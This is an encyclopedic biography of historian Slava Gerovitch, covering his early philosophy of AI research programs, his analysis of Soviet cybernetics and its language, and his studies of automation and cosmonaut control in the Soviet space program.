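# Slava Gerovitch, historian of Soviet cybernetics, spaceflight and mathematics

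## From artificial intelligence in Moscow to the history of cybernetics at MIT

Slava Gerovitch (Vyacheslav Alexandrovich Gerovitch, born in Moscow in 1963) is a historian of Soviet science and technology. He has written books on Soviet cybernetics and the Soviet space program, and more recently he has studied the social life of Soviet mathematicians. He is a senior lecturer in the mathematics department of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he also directs a research program for high school students. He came to history after earning a degree in applied mathematics and writing a dissertation on the philosophy of artificial intelligence, both in Moscow.

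Cybernetics, the subject of his first book, is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in 1948. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system registers the result of its last action and uses it to correct the next one. History News Network's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union* gives the everyday examples of a human body that sweats or shakes to regulate its temperature and a robot vacuum cleaner that hits a wall, turns and drives on. The ambitious aim of cybernetics was to describe both in the same terms.

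The biography on MIT's *Slava Gerovitch* page lists three degrees: a master's in applied mathematics from the Moscow oil and gas institute (1985), a PhD in philosophy of science from Moscow's Institute for the History of Natural Science and Technology (1992), and a PhD in history and social study of science from MIT (1999). The 1992 degree is a candidate of sciences, a Soviet and Russian research degree usually called a PhD in English. The dissertation for it is dated 1991 and bears the name of the Academy of Sciences of the USSR, but the Soviet Union had dissolved by the time the degree was awarded. The MIT doctorate is from the program in science, technology and society (STS), a field that uses history, sociology and anthropology to study science and technology.

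### The Moscow work on artificial intelligence

Gerovitch studied in the school of automation and computer technology at the Gubkin oil and gas institute. Within a year of graduating, he wrote a three-page conference paper (1986) on the use of computers in the humanities and the "problem of understanding" that it raises. Another paper, in 1987, treated human understanding as an object of basic research. In 1989, he addressed the influence of the philosophy of science on AI research at a seminar in Novosibirsk.

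Gerovitch's dissertation, *The Dynamics of Research Programs in the Artificial Intelligence Field* (1991), drew these interests together. He complained that historians of AI were mostly AI specialists or philosophers interested in thinking, and that hardly any philosophers of science had studied AI as a research field with a community of scientists. Existing surveys also tended to sort the work by task, with separate chapters for language, games and vision. Gerovitch granted that this shows the field at one moment, but it hides how the field changes over time, because a single approach often turns up in several tasks at once.

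His unit of description was the "research program", a concept he adapted from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. For Lakatos, a research program has a hard core of assumptions that its followers refuse to give up, a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust when an experiment goes badly, and a "positive heuristic" that guides them to the next problems. Gerovitch held that neither this scheme in its usual form nor Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific change fits AI, because AI is engineering as much as science. One can read the same AI result as knowledge about thinking or as the design of a device.

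So he reassigned the parts. The hard core became a model of thinking that AI researchers borrow from a neighboring science. The protective belt became the computer program that realizes the model. The positive heuristic became the problems of that same neighboring science, together with the programming tools that suit them. On these definitions AI had five research programs:

| Program | Model at its core | Where the model comes from |
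|---|---|---|
| Logicist | Thinking is logical inference | Logic |
| Heuristic | Thinking is the search for a path through a maze | Psychology |
| Connectionist | A neural network without a fixed chain of command | Neurophysiology |
| Evolutionary | Random mutation and natural selection | Biology |
| Cognitive | Thinking is coming to know something | Epistemology |

To judge how a program was doing, Gerovitch pictured AI research as movement through an "intellectual space" with two dimensions, problems and methods. A program progresses when it enlarges the space with new problems and methods, and degenerates when it covers only what people already know. Gerovitch used this criterion to trace the history of AI by decade. The first four programs appeared in the 1950s, and all four progressed without competing because so many problems were untouched. In the 1960s researchers moved from laboratory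 puzzles to real tasks, and the older programs fell into crisis while the new cognitive program advanced. Scientific and engineering standards of success diverged in the 1970s, when the heuristic program did better as engineering and the cognitive program did better as science. By the 1980s the logicist, heuristic and cognitive programs were mostly supplying products to a commercial market, while the connectionist program made scientific progress.

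The later success of neural networks has supported that last judgment, but many people already shared it by 1991, several years into the revival of neural-network research. The criterion behind it is less sound. Lakatos asked whether a program predicts new facts, but the version Gerovitch put forward for his defense leaves out prediction. It is also hard to see how anyone would measure the volume of a space of problems and methods, or tell a program that solves new problems from one that only takes them on.

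The third chapter is closer in spirit to his later books. Its subject is what Gerovitch called reflection, the picture that scientists form of their own work. He wanted to keep what AI researchers did strictly apart from what they said about it, which is awkward because a researcher who builds a machine model of scientific reasoning is also describing their own job. He also took the old question "Can a machine think?" more seriously than most engineers would have. In his account, the debate over it largely determined which terms, tasks and methods researchers chose and how they evaluated the finished system, a view that leads easily to a history of science that begins with vocabulary.

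In a 1990 preprint and three 1994 book chapters, Gerovitch also examined how cybernetics and AI had treated self-organization, the appearance of order in a system without an outside designer. In one chapter he distinguishes a classical from a non-classical cybernetic conception of the idea. The volumes were edited by A. A. Pechenkin, the philosopher who had supervised his dissertation. In 1991 Gerovitch also published a two-page critique of Vladimir Lefebvre, a Soviet-born mathematical psychologist who wrote formulas for how people represent their own and one another's thoughts. Lefebvre called this reflection, and the critique is related to the dissertation's section on models of reflection.

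### How Soviet cybernetics became the subject

Gerovitch was already writing about cybernetics before he started at MIT. The historical chapter of his dissertation opens with a section on the cybernetic context in which the AI programs arose, and his papers on self-organization sort and compare cybernetic ideas. But the dissertation was about the American AI community. He chose it because AI had begun in the United States and because he wanted to study a single national community whose members were in close contact. Soviet, West European and Japanese work served only as a supplement. None of these early papers mentions Soviet politics in its title.

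Gerovitch came to the Soviet side of the history through Loren Graham, a historian of Russian and Soviet science in MIT's STS program, whose research assistant he was from 1991 to 1997. A curriculum vitae hosted by MIT lists archival research for Graham's book *The Ghost of the Executed Engineer* (1993) and for a project on recent changes in Russian science, as well as the Russian translation, published in 1998, of Graham's survey *Science in Russia and the Soviet Union*. Graham also advised Gerovitch's MIT dissertation, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Slava (Vyacheslav Alexandrovich) Gerovitch*.

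A talk Gerovitch gave at the History of Science Society's meeting in Santa Fe in November 1993 marks his turn from artificial intelligence to history. It was called "Artificial Intelligence with a National Face", with a subtitle about comparing the "cognitive styles" of Americans and Soviets, and he published a chapter under the same main title in 2011. According to *History of Cybernetics*, a web page of summaries of his work, he argued that AI specialists in both countries were looking for universal, timeless mechanisms of thinking and behavior. But they generalized from the ways of organizing people and making decisions that they knew from their own societies, so their models reflected local habits.

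Here Gerovitch returned to the question of his dissertation, which was where AI researchers get their models of thinking. In 1991 he had answered that they borrow them from a neighboring science, but now he traced the models to the surrounding culture. By 2011 he had also changed "cognitive styles" in the subtitle to "cultural metaphors for thought", which shifts the claim from how Americans and Soviets think to how they talk about thinking. The later claim is easier to defend, since a historian can document a metaphor from texts much more easily than a national style of thought.

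Other historians' research offers mixed support for Gerovitch's thesis. Olessia Kirtchik, in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI*, places the Soviet Academy's AI research of the 1970s and 1980s within a larger movement to rationalize how the country was governed. This fits the thesis, since specialists in a state that tried to administer everything looked to AI for help with control. *Rules of creative thinking*, a study of Soviet cybernetic psychology, describes a case that is harder to fit, that of the Soviet engineering psychologist Veniamin Pushkin. Pushkin ran experiments on human problem solving and concluded that the Logic Theory Machine, the AI program of the Americans Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, did not capture the mechanisms of human creative thinking. The dispute was between an American and a Soviet model, but Pushkin argued that the Americans were wrong about people in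 general, so a cultural explanation must also account for his experiments.

After Santa Fe, Gerovitch focused mainly on Soviet material. In April 1994 he spoke at MIT on "the man-machine metaphor" and ideological disputes in Soviet science of the 1950s. In January 1996 the journal *Technology and Culture* published his article on how Soviet historians of science and technology had changed their discourse under perestroika, which applied the analysis of language to his own profession. In August 1996 he gave a talk in London titled "Negative Feedback: The Anti-Cybernetics Campaign in the Soviet Union". By May 1997 he was lecturing under the main title of his 1999 dissertation, *Speaking Cybernetically: The Soviet Remaking of an American Science*.

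These dates establish the sequence of events, but Gerovitch's motive has to be inferred. In Sivkov and Gerovitch (2023), *Memory of the Space Era*, a Russian-language interview with the anthropologist Denis Sivkov, Gerovitch calls Soviet cybernetics his first big research project in America but gives no reason for choosing it. The most likely explanation is that the subject drew on nearly all his experience. He knew computing and the philosophy of AI, and Graham's projects had taken him into Russian archives. Cybernetics was also a case in which a comparison between people and machines, of the kind he had been analyzing since 1986, had become a political quarrel. It is unclear from the dates how much of the choice was Graham's suggestion.

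### What MIT taught

In the same interview, Gerovitch recalls that his graduate school teachers told students they would get a box of tools rather than a general method, and should take out whatever a given source required. The courses covered general, economic and gender history, anthropology, sociology and postmodern philosophy. He names four tools that he used in his own work: discourse analysis, the sociological analysis of group interests, the anthropological analysis of culture and ritual, and the deconstruction of rhetoric.

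He contrasts this with the training of general historians, who in his view tend to choose one kind of source, such as readers' letters to a newspaper or the records of collective farms in one province, and apply one strict procedure to it. Historians of science use a wider range of sources, and may need scientific articles, institutional archives and political decisions for a single story. He concedes that this approach is vulnerable because it is unsystematic and leaves gaps, and he is happy for someone with other tools to see something he missed. General historians might not recognize themselves in his description, but it shows how far he had moved from his 1991 dissertation, in which he first chose a methodological scheme and then applied it to the historical material. Even in Moscow, though, he had refused to use Lakatos's ideas unchanged.

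In anthropology, students learned to regard engineers as a tribe with its own rituals, and to work out how an outsider might enter that culture and interview its members. One teacher, who had done anthropological work among physicists at the Livermore laboratory, an American nuclear weapons center, liked to say that when an interviewee takes offense and starts shouting that the interviewer is wrong, the conversation has reached something important. Students were therefore supposed to interrupt smooth, well-rehearsed stories with uncomfortable questions until they got an unrehearsed reaction. Gerovitch says that he often did this, and that some of the people he interviewed seemed relieved afterward, having held things back for years, even from colleagues. The engineers might describe these interviews differently.

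He needed these techniques less for the cybernetics project, for which he interviewed perhaps fifteen Soviet cyberneticians and relied mainly on archives. Analysis of language was more important. It was in fashion at MIT in the early 1990s, along with postmodernism, and Gerovitch says that he absorbed these currents "to some extent". He accepts that no language could describe past events with complete neutrality, because whoever tells a story must select events and decide where one concept ends and another begins, but he does not conclude that all versions are equally good. The students also read Bruno Latour and Michel Callon, whose actor-network theory treats machines as participants in events alongside people. Gerovitch found the theory philosophically interesting but not very useful for describing what happened in a particular case.

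Gerovitch's 1999 MIT dissertation was the first large work to come out of this training. His 2002 book, *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak*, presents Soviet cybernetics as a reform movement with its own language.

### Posts before the mathematics department

Gerovitch was on the staff of the Moscow institute from 1992 to 2003, rising from junior to senior researcher. Those years overlapped with his studies at MIT and his first American jobs. After Graham's survey, he also translated into Russian an essay by the historian of physics Peter Galison on "trading zones", places where specialists with different vocabularies cooperate. A Moscow journal for the history of science published the translation in 2004.

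His main support in America came from the Dibner Institute for the History of Science and Technology. It gave him a graduate fellowship from 1996 to 1998 and a postdoctoral fellowship from 1999 to 2001. It then employed him for two years on a project about recent science and technology, where he worked on the history of the Apollo spacecraft's computer. He returned as a research associate from 2004 to 2006. He was also senior tutor in Harvard's history of science department from 2000 to 2002.

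Gerovitch began teaching at MIT in 1999, the year he received his doctorate, and remained a lecturer in the STS program until 2011. He taught The History of Computing, which was close to his research, and three courses further from it: The Rise of Modern Science, Neuroscience and Society, and Disease and Society in America. In 2009, while still lecturing in STS, he took up a post in the mathematics department.

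## The language of Soviet cybernetics

In the early 1950s the Soviet press called cybernetics a reactionary pseudoscience. In 1961 the Communist Party named it among the sciences that would build communism, and by the end of that decade it had become a shallow fashion. In *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak*, which grew out of his MIT dissertation, Gerovitch (2002) traces these reversals through two languages that competed and eventually merged.

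### Newspeak, cyberspeak and their merger

Gerovitch's argument starts with scientists under late Stalinism, who had to justify their research in ideological terms. He called the value-laden ideological language of official Soviet discourse "newspeak", after George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Its words combined description with judgment, so nobody had to argue for the judgment. Šekrst and Skansi (2023), in *Newspeak and Cyberspeak*, give several of his examples: "Marxism" was always praise, "idealism" and "formalism" were always blame, and "conciliatoriness" stood for the whole claim that it is wrong to seek peace in the situation at hand.

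The key terms also had flexible meanings. "Formalism" was at first a neutral name for the mathematician David Hilbert's approach to the foundations of mathematics, but it became an accusation in 1930 during a dispute over Marxist philosophy. In 1936 *Pravda* used it against an opera by Dmitri Shostakovich, and critics also used it against linguists. No ordinary definition covers all these cases. "Idealism", in philosophy the doctrine that mind is more basic than matter, was used just as broadly. Sof'ia Ianovskaia had to confess in print to "idealistic confusion" for her part in publishing a Russian translation of a logic textbook.

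Gerovitch's account is more than a history of censorship, because it shows that words with flexible meanings could protect people as well as harm them. *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War* (Gerovitch, 2001) describes how, in the early 1950s, the mathematician Aleksandr Aleksandrov condemned Hilbert's formalism as a form of idealism. He then separated the "objective content" of a theory from its philosophical interpretation, and concluded that Soviet mathematicians should keep developing formal logic.

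Cyberspeak, the rival vocabulary, came from a circle of scientists around Norbert Wiener that met at ten conferences between 1946 and 1953. Gerovitch lists the sources of its terms in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009). The cyberneticians took "homeostasis" from physiology, "goal" from psychology, "feedback" from control engineering, "entropy" from thermodynamics, and "signal" and "noise" from communication engineering, and applied each word equally to organisms, machines and societies. In a typical statement, Sergei Sobolev, the chief mathematician of the Soviet nuclear weapons program, wrote that in cybernetics a machine is any system capable of actions that lead to a specific goal, and so living beings, including people, are machines. This conclusion follows from the cyberspeak definition of a machine, but in newspeak it invites the grave charge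 of being "mechanistic".

Soviet enthusiasts of the late 1950s considered the computer a source of objective truth, and they claimed the same objectivity for cyberspeak, the language that went with it. They wanted to replace the "vague" language of the social and life sciences with something a computer could process. Adopting cyberspeak therefore meant challenging people whose authority rested on the older language. Geneticists returned as "biological cyberneticians" and challenged the followers of Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist who had driven genetics out of Soviet biology in 1948. Economists described the whole economy as a system of control loops that computers could optimize, an idea that threatened the officials in charge of planning. The political challenge was less direct. Sobolev insisted that there are no idealistic or materialistic facts because "a fact is always a fact", which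 would leave the Party's philosophers with nothing to judge.

In a separate study, Gerovitch examined the dispute of the 1950s and 1960s between orthodox followers of Ivan Pavlov, who explained behavior through reflexes, and the new "cybernetic physiologists". The Pavlovians compared the nervous system to a telephone switchboard. Their opponents compared the body to a servomechanism (a device that corrects its own motion by feedback) and the brain to a computer. Each side accused the other of mechanistic thinking but saw nothing mechanistic in its own comparisons. Since both sides compared people to machines, neither can have objected to machine metaphors as such. Gerovitch concludes that the scientific usefulness of these metaphors was closely tied to their political meaning.

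The languages merged once the authorities adopted cybernetics. In 1961 the Academy of Sciences' council on cybernetics published a volume called *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, and philosophers began fitting the field into dialectical materialism, the official Soviet philosophy of science. Gerovitch calls the result CyberNewspeak and gives the slogan "scientific management of society" as an example. The Russian word *upravlenie* made the blending easier because it can mean control, management or government. The slogan suggests the exactness of an engineer's feedback loop, but the existing managers stay in charge.

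### The campaign against Wiener

Gerovitch studied one episode in particular detail, the press campaign against cybernetics in the early 1950s. His 2001 article "'Russian Scandals'" compares the campaign with experiments by the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett. Bartlett had one person read a short story and write it down from memory. A second person read only that version and reproduced it for a third, and so on down a chain. The story got shorter as it was passed on. Unfamiliar details dropped out, and people replaced whatever puzzled them with something that made sense in their own culture. Serial reproduction, as Bartlett called this, resembles a parlor game then known in English as "Russian scandal", and he later recalled that the young Wiener had given him the idea of using the game.

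In January 1950 *Time* put an early computer, the Harvard Mark III, on its cover with the line "Can Man Build a Superman?" That May Boris Agapov, science editor of the Soviet *Literary Gazette*, ridiculed the American fascination with "thinking machines" and singled out Wiener. In *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015), Gerovitch infers from Agapov's piece that he had never read Wiener's *Cybernetics* and knew about the subject only from that issue of *Time*, possibly mostly from the cover.

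Other writers took Agapov's article as a signal from the authorities. The psychologist Mikhail Iaroshevskii published two attacks of his own and drew most of his arguments from Agapov. Like Agapov, he had not read Wiener's book, which was hard to get by then because Soviet libraries had withdrawn it.

The distortions grew as critics borrowed from one another. When Wiener warned that the computer revolution was "bound to devalue the human brain", he was criticizing capitalism, under which people of average ability would have nothing left to sell. Iaroshevskii read this as hatred of humanity and wrote that "semanticists-cannibals" conclude from it that most of the human race must be exterminated. Wiener had also remarked that "information is information, not matter or energy". Critics turned this into the claim that information has nothing to do with matter or consciousness, and said that cybernetics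 led straight to religion. By the end they were calling cybernetics both idealistic and mechanistic, and both a pseudoscience and an effective weapon. Writers copying one another could easily produce such contradictions, which a single author with a plan would probably have noticed.

Gerovitch treats the campaign as propaganda that kept itself going, with each article supplying material for the next, whereas earlier historians had usually thought that Party and government agencies started it. An article in the online science publication T-invariant (2023) gives his view some support. In genetics, Lysenko's supporters used ideology to eliminate their scientific rivals, but cybernetics had no such split among scientists, and its persecutors came from outside.

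The comparison with Bartlett has limits, however. His subjects were trying to remember a story, whereas Soviet journalists had an anti-American quota to fill and good reason to make Wiener sound worse. Misremembering also doesn't explain why libraries would withdraw a book, so somebody with authority must have acted too. Serial reproduction explains what the accusations contained much better than why editors kept printing them.

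### Computers without cybernetics

In January 1950, the month of the *Time* cover, the Soviet government secretly ordered two competing projects to build large high-speed computers. That September Mikhail Lavrent'ev, who directed the Academy's computer institute, told his staff that they were 10 to 15 years behind the Americans and must catch up within five.

Gerovitch writes that Soviet scientists faced two conflicting slogans of the period, to "overtake and surpass" Western science and to "criticize and destroy" it. Computer specialists resolved the conflict by what he calls de-ideologization. They divided a Western theory into an objective core, which they kept, and a philosophical shell, which they left to the critics. The critics went along with this, objecting to comparisons between computers and minds or societies but praising the machines themselves as a real achievement.

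Soviet specialists separated the two largely through vocabulary, writing "storage" for computer memory and "data" for information. The editor of the Russian translation of Claude Shannon's "Mathematical Theory of Communication", the founding paper of information theory, renamed it "The Statistical Theory of Electrical Signal Transmission" and used the preface to call cybernetics the product of "philosophizing ignoramuses", an insult that Iaroshevskii had also used. Some of those who repeated such accusations understood the science well, and this editor used the insult as cover for publishing Shannon's mathematics.

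Specialists who presented the computer as a giant calculator could not easily propose it as a tool for biology or sociology. Military demand narrowed its uses further. The cosmonaut Georgii Grechko, who worked on the Academy's BESM computer in the mid-1950s, recalled that the nuclear weapons designers used it by day and the rocket designers by night, with perhaps five minutes left for the Institute of Theoretical Astronomy. A commission recommended keeping at least 20 percent of the Academy's computer time for unclassified science, but its members, all of them defense researchers, often divided the time among themselves.

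The engineers Mikhail Kartsev and Nikolai Matiukhin had access to one of the few copies of Wiener's book in the country, and in 1954 they argued for civilian uses of computers such as economic planning. Both then spent their careers building military computers. It is hard to say how much the ideological barrier further limited civilian use, because biologists would have had very little computer time even if nobody had objected to their metaphors.

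Secrecy was another obstacle, and fear of spies was only one reason for it. The Ministry of Machine-Building, which ran the competing computer project, repeatedly blocked the Academy from announcing its machine. Gerovitch suspects that the ministry also used classification to hide technical details from the Academy. In 1955 one of the Academy's engineers complained of knowing more about foreign research than about the ministry's.

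The defense work that had kept computers separate from cybernetics later helped rehabilitate the field. After Stalin died in March 1953 and the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device five months later, the scientists behind the military programs had enough standing to answer critics. In August 1955 the journal *Problems of Philosophy*, which had published fierce attacks on cybernetics, printed a defense of it by Sobolev and two colleagues from military computing, who had read Wiener in classified libraries. According to Gerovitch's account in *Nautilus*, they argued that cybernetics worked and must therefore be ideologically correct. They did not try to reconcile it with dialectical materialism.

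### Why there was no Soviet internet

The most ambitious cybernetic project was a national computer network for running the economy. In 1959 the military engineer Anatolii Kitov proposed linking computers at large factories and government agencies into one management system, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did not support it. The cybernetician Viktor Glushkov later promoted his own network, which also failed.

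Gerovitch's "InterNyet: Why the Soviet Union Did Not Build a Nationwide Computer Network" (2008) argues that the obstacle was more political than technical. The reformers wanted to change the government with "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined". Economic information was a source of power, and a network that collected it and calculated the best plan would have taken that power from officials. The officials seldom refused proposals outright, but reviewed and reorganized them until nothing was left.

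The government computerized economic management in the 1970s but did not change who managed what. Each industrial ministry built its own system, incompatible with the others, and kept its information to itself. Gerovitch reports that the number of documents circulating in the economy rose from roughly 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s, or 3,000 for every Soviet citizen. A factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to produce an ordinary flat iron.

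CIA analysts read the publications of Soviet cybernetics enthusiasts as government policy, and in October 1962 President Kennedy's adviser Arthur Schlesinger Jr. warned that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics would bring "a tremendous advantage". In the Baltic Worlds essay, Gerovitch contrasts these fears with the condition of the Moscow institute responsible for designing the economic system. The institute received its first computer in 1967 and installed it in a high school because it had no building of its own. Its first "network" consisted of two computers. When the institute's economists asked the Ministry of Defense to share the military network, the ministry replied that it already got all the money it asked for and that if they cooperated, neither would get any.

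Gerovitch finds it ironic that Soviet officials praised cybernetics but stalled its projects, while the Americans dropped the word and built a network in its spirit, the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet funded by the Defense Department. He draws a lesson about the power of subtle metaphors, since J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who promoted networking at the Pentagon, had attended Wiener's lectures and thought of the computer as a communication device. But Gerovitch also writes that the funding agency had more money than its researchers could spend and a modest first goal, sharing computers among research groups, and these two facts may explain most of the difference.

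Media scholar Benjamin Peters (2016) recalls working in Moscow archives with few contacts until 2008, when Gerovitch emailed him a draft of "InterNyet". Peters went on to write a full history of Soviet attempts to build a national computer network between 1959 and 1989, *How Not to Network a Nation*, which Gerovitch reviewed in 2017. Peters reverses the usual Cold War contrast, arguing that the ARPANET succeeded through well-managed state subsidies and collaboration, while the Soviet projects failed because self-interested institutions competed without restraint. Gerovitch had already described the Soviet ministries as "separate fiefdoms", and Peters made their rivalry the center of a general argument about the two economic systems.

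### Reception and later work

In November 2003 the book received an honorable mention for the Wayne S. Vucinich Book Prize, which the American Association for the Advancement of Slavic Studies awarded for an outstanding monograph in its field. The committee called it "scientifically-informed, sociologically-acute and politically-savvy" and praised its comparison with the United States. In a promotional endorsement, David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet atomic project who had published on Soviet cybernetics in 1974, called it by far the best-informed account of the subject.

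Holloway's praise for the research is understandable, since Gerovitch used extensive new archival material. For the 2001 article on computers, which partly overlaps with the book, he drew on four Moscow archives, including those of the Academy and the Communist Party. This material let him compare Lavrent'ev's private remarks or a ministry's complaint to the censors with what the newspapers were printing.

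Reviews appeared in journals of history, sociology, economics and computing, including Harley Balzer's in the *American Historical Review* and David Clark's in the *British Journal for the History of Science*. Peter Wolcott's review in the *IEEE Annals of the History of Computing* extended the argument beyond the Soviet Union and left readers to identify the value-laden but empty terms in today's discussions of science and politics.

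Šekrst and Skansi have since done something close to that. They found almost no other research on cyberspeak and newspeak, so they based their work on Gerovitch's book. They look for traces of cyberspeak in modern science, such as the habit of describing a mind in terms of inputs, outputs and functions, and they analyze newspeak in Vladimir Putin's speeches about the war in Ukraine. Their work shows that the concepts apply well outside their original Soviet setting, though using "newspeak" for both Stalinist editorials and present-day speeches may make the term less historically precise.

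The University of Nagoya Press published a Japanese edition of the book in 2023, and Gerovitch's chapter "Cybernetics Across Cultures" followed in 2024. In a comparison of the Soviet Union with the United States and France, he has written that the three countries applied similar mathematical models to a similar range of problems, but that people in each attached different political and cultural meanings to cybernetic ideas. Olessia Kirtchik's research on Soviet AI begins roughly where the book ends.

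### Language as a cause

Explanations that rely mainly on language have difficulty accounting for the history of Soviet physics. Ideologists could call quantum mechanics and relativity "idealistic" as readily as they attacked genetics, and some physicists at Moscow University tried to use the charge against their rivals in the Academy. But in 1949 the Academy's physicists reportedly stopped the attack by pointing out that nuclear weapons depended on these theories. Gerovitch himself quotes the historian Nikolai Krementsov's suggestion that if the superpowers had competed in biological weapons instead, the geneticists would probably have escaped and the physicists might have been purged. Cybernetics recovered in a similar way, after Stalin's death and with weapons scientists sponsoring it.

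Gerovitch replies that he never treated language as a separate force. In his book, changing attitudes to cybernetics reflect shifts in scientific language and method, in the balance of power among scientists, and in their political role. He regards newspeak and cyberspeak as strategies that scientists developed for their own purposes, and argues that the choice between them changed what scientists studied as well as what they said. His best evidence for this is the narrow Soviet idea of the computer as a calculator. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the thesis harder to test. If scientists were able to speak cyberspeak in 1955 because they had built the hydrogen bomb, much of their success was due to the bomb.

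Language explains more about who joined the movement. Geneticists, linguists and mathematical economists shared neither a weapons project nor a ministry, but they could all restate their problems in terms of information and control, which gave them a respectable name to work under. Language also helps to explain the decline, because cyberspeak became as flexible as the newspeak it was supposed to replace. Its vocabulary was general enough to suit any policy as well as any discipline, so ministry officials could talk about "optimal control" as fluently as reformers could.

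## Control and memory in the Soviet space program

Gerovitch came to the history of spaceflight through computers. In 2001, a year before his cybernetics book appeared, he joined a project led by David Mindell, an MIT historian of technology, on the history of the Apollo guidance computer, which helped American crews steer to the Moon and land there. The Sloan and Dibner foundations funded this project and four similar ones to test the web as a medium for history (Mindell 2002). The historians put documents and transcripts online for retired engineers to discuss. Gerovitch told Sivkov that this was a social network before social networks existed, and that the veterans found it hard to get used to. The online forum never took shape, but the in-person meetings went well, and Mindell later published the book *Digital Apollo*.

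Gerovitch led one of those meetings just after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He remembers that he had planned it for September 12, and that his colleagues told him to go ahead because historians had a duty to keep working. But the project's archive gives September 14 as the date of the meeting, where the Apollo programmer Alex Kosmala (2001) introduced himself. The transcript in MIT's *Apollo Guidance Computer Project* supports the later date, since Gerovitch tells the veterans that Mindell is on the radio program *Science Friday* that day. Gerovitch later studied memory errors of this kind, in which people remember something as closer than it was to the event that gave it meaning.

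He was already working on the Soviet side by then. He told the veterans that American astronauts had distrusted the electronics, whereas the Soviets had worried about how far they could trust the humans.

### Flying without a computer

The Soviet Union had lagged in computing on the ground, and Gerovitch wanted to know whether it had lagged in space too. On his website *Computing in the Soviet Space Program* (2003), he dates the first guidance computer on an American piloted ship to 1965, in the Gemini program. The first Soviet piloted ship with one, Soyuz T-2, flew in June 1980. The gap of "about ten years" after Apollo that he gave Sivkov is therefore slightly too short.

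Gerovitch explains that Soviet crews managed in the meantime partly because their engineers were used to purely automatic control and made it more reliable by installing two or three copies of a system. The computers on American ships did calculations that let crews take a larger part in steering. Soviet engineers had less need of such computers because they didn't plan to give crews that role. Viktor Przhiyalkovsky, who led the design of onboard computers, told Gerovitch in an interview that analog systems were at first "quite sufficient".

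A simpler explanation for the gap, also on the website, is that no Soviet organization could meet the specifications when the designers of Soyuz tried to get a digital computer for it in the early 1960s. So the engineers' habits cannot be the whole reason. They explain more about how a computer was used once one was available. The Argon-11S, the first digital computer on a Soviet spacecraft, guided an unpiloted ship around the Moon and back in August 1969 with four tortoises on board. In the piloted version, which never carried a crew, the computer was part of the automatic control system, and the cosmonauts would have had no access to it.

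### The controls of Gagarin's Vostok

In *Human-Machine Issues in the Soviet Space Program* (2006), Gerovitch examines the usual explanations for why the Soviet Vostok gave its pilot fewer controls than the American Mercury, and finds all of them partisan. Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space aboard Vostok in April 1961. Its control panel had 4 switches and 35 indicators, while Mercury's had 56 switches and 76 indicators. Both ships could fly with nobody on board. In an emergency, a Vostok cosmonaut could turn the ship to the right angle and fire the rocket that brought it down. A Mercury astronaut could also separate the ship from its booster, release the parachutes and correct the control system.

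Spacecraft designers liked to explain the Soviet reliance on automation by weight. Vostok's rocket could lift 4.5 tons and American rockets less than 2, so, they argued, only the Soviets could carry spare sets of automatic equipment. Gerovitch objects that this explanation assumes, without proving it, that machines are more reliable than people. The designers could have used the extra weight for better manual controls. They also admitted that they carried spare sets because the automatic equipment was so unreliable.

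Cosmonauts blamed the engineers' background in artillery and rocketry, where nobody had to think about a pilot. But Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, had started out building gliders, and two of his deputies had been prominent aircraft designers. When his bureau discussed lunar exploration in 1963, one of these aircraft designers argued for automatic craft, while a rocket designer wanted piloted ones.

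A medical explanation, that doctors feared a cosmonaut might lose his mind in orbit, is no more convincing, because the leading physician wanted Gagarin to do more during the flight. Korolev wanted him to touch nothing. Days before the launch, Khrushchev had asked about the cosmonaut's psychological stability, and Korolev had to give his personal assurance. The engineers put a digital lock on the manual controls and left the combination on board in a sealed envelope, but two people separately told it to Gagarin before he took off.

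Gerovitch finds a better reason for Vostok's automation in the ship's military origins. In 1958 Korolev's bureau mainly built missiles, and a piloted ship had to compete for approval with a reconnaissance satellite. Konstantin Feoktistov, who led the group behind the piloted ship, presented it as a craft that could also fly without a crew and bring back a whole set of cameras. Some officials asked who was going to use the radio and the cameras. He deflected their questions, but the ship now had to be fully automatic. The bureau finished the automatic controls by early 1960 and only then started on the manual ones. Gerovitch therefore asks why Vostok had manual controls at all. They were a backup and allowed more chances to land, but above all they reassured the cosmonaut. The story about the officials comes from Feoktistov's memoir, so it deserves the same caution as the explanations it replaces.

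### Who makes the decisions

Gerovitch argues that whoever controls the ship makes the decisions, so its design reflects who held power in the program. This argument does not fit Vostok very well, because the bureau had chosen an automatic ship before there were any cosmonauts to overrule. It fits Soyuz, the more complex ship that followed, much better.

By then the two groups were openly at odds. The cosmonauts argued that a person can repair things and deal with the unexpected. The engineers replied that an automatic ship could make test flights without a crew and that its cosmonauts would need less training. The engineers had the stronger position because Korolev influenced crew selection and flight control as well as design and could go directly to Khrushchev, while the cosmonauts had no voice on the commission that planned the flights. The cosmonauts pointed out that aircraft designers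 regularly consulted experienced pilots. Korolev's successor, Vasilii Mishin, responded by proposing to train his engineers as cosmonauts. The two sides eventually compromised, and a typical crew had a military pilot in command, a civilian engineer and a researcher.

In a lecture, *Construction of the Soviet Cosmonaut*, Gerovitch discusses a proposal to let cosmonauts release the backup parachute by hand. The Soviet program rejected it, while American astronauts were demanding the same thing. In 1967 the parachute system of Soyuz 1 failed, killing Vladimir Komarov, who had no way to override it manually.

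Engineers also wrote about the crew in the language that Gerovitch had studied in his first book. Specialists called the cosmonaut a "living link" in the control system and measured his delay time and bandwidth. The cybernetician Igor Poletaev had advised that an operator does his work better the more it resembles that of an automaton, and the designers followed this advice. Yet they also relied on cosmonauts to use their own judgment in an emergency, a double demand that Gerovitch calls the "paradox of disciplined initiative". During Voskhod 2 in March 1965, Alexei Leonov's spacesuit swelled on the first spacewalk and he could not get back into the airlock. The rules required him to report this and wait for instructions, but he lowered the pressure in the suit without asking.

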